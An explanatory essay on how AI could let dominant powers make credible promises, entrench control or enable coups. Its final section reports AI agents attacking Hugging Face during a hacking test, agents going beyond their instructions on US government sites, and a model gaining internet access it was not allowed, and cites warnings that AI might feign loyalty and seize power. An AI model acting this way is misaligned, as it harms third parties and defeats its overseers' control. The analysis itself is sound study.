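A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest find that this fails if the government bears the loss however it behaves later. In an example based on their model, a restrained state would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. An aggressive state would accept up to 130, because it also expects to gain 100 from dominance afterwards. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too. The same problem arises if the losses come in later instalments.

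Much the same applies to allies. A supplier that plans to exploit dependence has more to gain from creating it than an honest supplier does, so it will subsidise chips, training and data centres. A customer can therefore infer little about a supplier's intentions from its early generosity.

Losses that depend on later behaviour work better. One kind, known as tying hands, makes leaders suffer for breaking a promise, usually through public embarrassment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the United States seemed to profit. Promises to allies may be somewhat more credible, because allies have friends in Congress and because the American companies that sell to them would object to a breach.

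Laws can help limit what a new leader does. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They warn that one proposed definition of armed conflict covers only operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons. For allies, Congress could require a notice period and a vote before the government cut off a treaty partner's AI services. As a precedent, a law of December 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. But that law can't make a president defend an ally, and a law on AI access would presumably need an exception for emergencies, which a determined president could stretch.

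### Guarantees that remove the option

Patell and Guest describe a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the feared action impossible or very difficult. For example, developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to help do so. As a weaker measure, developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how they want it to behave.

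Nobody can yet guarantee that models will refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret model existed and that the known model would not help build a successor that lacked this guarantee. Even harmless-looking research might produce a dangerous weapon.

A model that respects sovereignty would help protect a dependent ally from spying or sabotage by the system running the ally's tax office. It would not stop the ally from losing access to the model, because switching off a server doesn't require the model's cooperation. The guarantee against a cut-off would be a working copy of the model on the ally's own chips. If the developer fears theft, a neutral party could hold the copy and release it only after a cut-off, as software companies sometimes arrange for their source code.

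Patell and Guest also describe three speculative mechanisms. The first is escrow, in which the United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. They suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control, where it could still use them remotely but the host could seize them. American-run data centres in Qatar would look a little like this, except that Qatar hosts a large American air base and relies on American protection. The stakes would also be too small. If the chips for those data centres cost $20 billion, that would be less than 3% of what the five largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, and the loss would matter even less to a much richer United States.

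Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or only within certain borders. Both sides would try to fool the weapons' sensors. Such weapons might reassure China, but they would do little for a country that mainly fears losing a service.

The last mechanism, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets if that state struck first. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by one member would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and sanctions returned within about a month, although Russia and China rejected the result.

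Allies could adapt the idea more easily than rivals could. The countries that supply machines, chips and memory could agree in advance to suspend export licences to the United States automatically if it cut off any of them without warning. The EU already has an instrument against economic coercion, but its governments have to vote before they can use it, which gives Washington time to win some of them over. An automatic rule would make the suppliers harder to divide. It would also be riskier, since a technical fault might look like a cut-off, and all the suppliers depend on American protection.

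Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they stop assuming that rivals are certain of the worst. A promise then only has to reduce a rival's fear enough that it doesn't attack, and perhaps only until the rival catches up. The same applies to allies, since ten years of dependable access would be worth a great deal to a state that used them to build an alternative. However, an AI leader that foresaw this might offer less.

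### An order that states could leave

Governments in both the American and Soviet alliances professed loyalty to the leading state, but the two leaders responded differently when members tried to pull back. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command and told American forces to leave. They left within about a year, and France remained an ally. In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to renew the treaty for a large American naval base, and the United States gave it up. Both countries later moved closer to the United States again voluntarily. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union sent in tanks and stopped it within days.

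So official statements and obedience are both poor evidence of consent. States' behavior once their alternatives improve is better evidence. A country that keeps its American contracts when it could easily switch suppliers probably values the arrangement, but if only countries without alternatives stay, they are tolerating it. Occasional defeats for the leader, such as a ruling against it that it obeys, would also be informative.

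Spending on backups is harder to interpret, because a state might keep a reserve even in an order it likes, as members of the International Energy Agency do with oil. Still, American firms and foreign governments began looking for alternatives after the June cut-off, which suggests distrust. If a leader punished partners for holding such reserves, that would be stronger evidence about the order than the reserves themselves.

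The evidence from the Gulf is mixed so far. Saudi Arabia has let Huawei run a cloud service there since 2023 and still received its American chips, so Washington tolerates some hedging. But the Saudi licence is narrower than the Emirates' terms. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, attributes the gap mainly to defence ties and compliance, and has seen no official statement linking it to Chinese ties. The April 2027 deadline may be more revealing. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's privileges without restructuring the company. If the United States insists on restructuring, the Emirates will have to choose between control of their main AI firm and easy access to American chips.

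## Could the dominant powers hold the same course for decades?

A dominant coalition could lose its hold if a new leader chose to give it up. Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and their successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, later gave up eastern Europe although he still had the troops to hold it. In 2026 Trump turned 80 and Xi turned 73. Over three decades several people will probably hold each of the top offices, and they would all have to keep choosing to make other states obey.

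*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could prevent such changes of course, even for millions of years. The paper considers AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It discusses four things that have destabilized governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies and values, and internal rebellion. It argues that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI, though it doesn't claim that the list is complete.

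### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other states destroyed it. Better living conditions abroad can also unsettle a government. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

A world government, or something nearly as extensive, would face no foreign threats. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to. A dominant coalition would fall well short of a world government. In an American-led order, China would remain outside with its own AI and nuclear weapons, and in a joint order each power would still be foreign to the other. AI therefore does less to remove foreign threats than to remove the other three sources of instability.

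### Ageing and death

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. China after Mao fits his view, since Mao died in September 1976 and his successors had begun to open the economy by the end of 1978. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that if nobody aged, the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. Both could be right, since Sandberg's average includes the many dictators who lose power long before old age. A coalition that had already lasted 20 years would probably have unusually secure leaders, so succession would matter more to it than the average implies.

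AI could make succession matter less by preserving the founders' goals. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of one of his papers, describes how a government could write a constitution, train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and store copies in several places. As newer systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

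Computers can keep a file unchanged almost indefinitely, but an AI system also has to apply its goals to events that nobody foresaw, and what it learns might change those goals. To limit this drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking many fresh copies of the system to judge the same dilemma, giving each the evidence in a different order. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all such drift, though they can't rule out every cause of it.

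The founders would also have to bind themselves. The AI's constitution would preserve very little if a later president could order programmers to rewrite it. But if the AI could refuse such an order, the leader who installed it couldn't have the constitution rewritten either, and few politicians would accept that.

### New technology and new values

The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to end once people have invented every major technology. They might end sooner for a coalition so dominant that no invention could help outsiders overtake it. A very cautious ruler could also forbid research, including philosophy that might change people's minds. MacAskill adds that better forecasting would make leaders less likely to lose power by mistake.

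None of this would help much in the first few decades, when AI would be producing new technologies fastest. Finnveden and colleagues themselves warn that AI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that a single year would bring a lot of turmoil. Leaders might then invest in stability just to survive. But only a power without serious rivals could safely ban research. If the United States stopped developing AI while Chinese companies were seven months behind, it would probably lose its lead within a year.

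### Internal rebellion

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, rebels would have no soldiers or officials to win over. Other rebels try to defeat forces that stay loyal, but Finnveden and colleagues expect a ruler with a large enough advantage in weapons and surveillance to stop them.

They estimate what it would cost to give every person an AI watcher of roughly human ability. In 2022, renting chips with about as much computing power as a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, which is roughly US GDP per person. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after ten years at those rates, a watcher would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. They also think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

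This part of the argument assumes a ruler who already has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and reliably loyal AI. It explains how such a ruler could stay in power but not how anyone would reach that position.

### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden and colleagues write mainly about what would be feasible rather than what is likely. They claim that an AI-based institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want this. Some authoritarian rulers have wanted lasting influence, and many people might want to rule out certain catastrophes for good. Leaders could also start with enough stability for a few decades and add more later. Finnveden and colleagues see getting different powers to agree as the main obstacle.

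MacAskill isn't very confident that his mechanisms will appear either. He thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that AI begins to improve itself explosively within ten years, but that would only be a first step towards lock-in.

Dominance for a few decades requires much less stability than million-year lock-in. If each of the four sources of instability had a 1% chance per year of ending the leaders' policy, the policy would have a 30% chance of lasting 30 years. If AI removed two of these sources, the chance would rise to 55%, and if it removed three, to 74%. Even with three removed, the policy would have only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Someone who finds million-year lock-in absurd can therefore still believe that AI would help a coalition last for decades.

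However, a stable government can change its foreign policy. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but it went from avoiding permanent alliances to leading NATO. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let its people change its course by voting.

### How a small group could seize a leading state

Those votes would no longer matter if a few people took control of the state. A coup has always required many people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys only him. The head of an AI company might build systems that are secretly loyal to her. Or a small group might gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, hacking and designing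 weapons.

A small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI gradually and for respectable reasons. Rising costs would drive out most developers, and a government might merge the rest into one national project to protect secrets. Companies would withhold dangerous abilities from the public, but a chief executive or president could demand an exception. Once AI did the research, the human researchers could lose their access along with their jobs. Outsiders might then not know how capable the best systems were. The group might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces did not intervene.

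All of this would require AI far more capable than today's. Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and governments to ensure that no one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, which partly meets the recommendation about suppliers.

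A successful coup in Washington could make American control of dependent states harsher. American technology executives lobbied against the cut-off of June 2026, but rulers who didn't need votes or the companies' support could ignore them. A law against cutting off allies would do little to restrain people who had just overthrown the constitution. Davidson and colleagues add that if the leading AI country became extremely dominant, the coup's leaders might effectively control the rest of the world.

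*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar result without a coup. If AI and robots did most of the work, elites would no longer depend on ordinary people and would have little reason to keep paying for schools or respecting elections. Giant AI companies, tied to the security services, could launch "the equivalent of national strikes" on whole countries by denying them essential software. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. The scenario depends on capable robots, and the companies would have much less power over other countries if competitors could copy their models cheaply.

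A seizure of power could instead break up the coalition. In December 1851 Louis-Napoleon, France's elected president, seized full power with the army's help. He wanted to revise the 1815 settlement on which the Concert of Europe was based. His campaign for Catholic rights at the holy places in Palestine helped start the dispute that led to the Crimean War.

New rulers in Washington might alarm their partners in the same way. Dutch and Japanese leaders could no longer tell their voters that they were following the lead of a fellow democracy. China would face a group that no court or legislature could restrain, and might try to win over the dependent states or prepare for war. If the coup only partly succeeded, rival factions might fight over the data centres, and foreign customers would lose their service whoever won.

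A ruler who expected to stay in power for 30 years would have one advantage as a partner, because no election could undo his agreements. A coup could still remove him, but it would probably do more to split a coalition of strong states than to free weak states that have no other supplier.

### What voters can stop

In November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, and opposition to data centres helped shape some of the main races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates in Texas and Ohio, the states at the centre of the building boom, used unease about the data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make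 Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit).

Industry money supported both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is partly backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these win totals are poor evidence of what voters wanted.

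Voters could weaken American dominance by blocking data centres, because the country has to keep adding computing power to hold its share. But in the election they were worried about effects at home, and the coverage gives no sign that they objected to pressure on other countries. The new Congress can investigate companies and withhold money, but Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down, remains president until January 2029.

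Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. If the United States and China dominated jointly, an election could change American policy within a few years, but a change in Chinese policy would more likely have to wait until Xi leaves power.

### What courts can stop

Anthropic's legal challenge to being designated a supply chain risk has tested how far courts will protect a developer from its own government. During the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on 25 September.

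The two cases concerned different rules, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals judges, who split two to one, didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But the majority held that the company's actions were what mattered, and Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that might stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary.

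Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

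The ruling also affects protection against coups. Davidson and colleagues want AI models to refuse to help anyone seize power. On the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could drop a supplier over a refusal it disliked, which gives developers a reason to leave such safeguards out.

Foreign governments can expect even less from American courts, and may have to hope that an American company sues over its own losses. In 2025, American importers persuaded two federal courts that the president had no authority for most of his new tariffs. The rulings were likely to help foreign exporters too, but the tariffs stayed in force while the government appealed.

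### Companies, employees and the state

Companies with customers abroad have good reason to oppose restrictions on what they can sell. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the decision, and in July the government agreed to let sales resume. But companies also profit when customers can't easily switch suppliers, so they are likely to oppose a cut-off while still helping to create the dependence that makes it a threat.

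Employees sometimes persuade a company to turn business away. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped an Israeli military unit from using some of its cloud and AI services. Employees had protested for months, and *The Guardian* had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also dismissed several of the protesters. Such pressure works best while companies need skilled employees who can resign, so it will weaken if AI takes over those employees' research. It also doesn't always protect foreign customers' access, since these employees wanted Microsoft to cut one off.

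Rivalry between the government and the developers makes it harder for one group to control both the best AI and the army. That protection would disappear if the government absorbed the companies, as Carvalho fears, or replaced every company that refused an order with one that obeyed.

### Can the leaders control their own AI?

Dominant powers can use AI to preserve their goals or replace disloyal officials only if the AI does what they want. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to ensure this, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. They argue that a government that only wanted stability would face an easier version, because it would need only human-level AI and could test it very slowly. But if developers keep building stronger systems without solving the problem, misaligned AI might rule everyone, including the coalition. Davidson and colleagues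 warn that AI might pretend to be loyal, help a coup succeed, and then seize power for itself.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers are still far from fully controlling their AI systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

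In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer, for example by collecting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the incidents did not appear to expose confidential information.

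That month a research model also gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

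These incidents are strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within their instructions, but weak evidence that the agents wanted power or that nobody will ever solve the problem. They also come from one company, and an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for ways into computers, unlike one that processes tax returns.

An order that lasted for decades would need much better reliability than this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on important decisions. If each of 11 systems independently had a 10% chance of deciding wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But more voters would not help if all the systems had the same flaw. If a shared flaw had a 2% chance of causing a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 45%. The attack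 on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents joined in the same unauthorised action, is a reason to worry about shared failures.

A serious failure wouldn't necessarily end the order, because its leaders might be able to switch the systems off and repair them. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops. But a laboratory can stop training for a week without losing much, while a coalition that governed through AI would have to keep faulty systems running or suspend much of its own administration. If the same models ran the tax offices and hospitals of dependent states, switching them off would shut down those services too and give those states a strong reason to hire people again.
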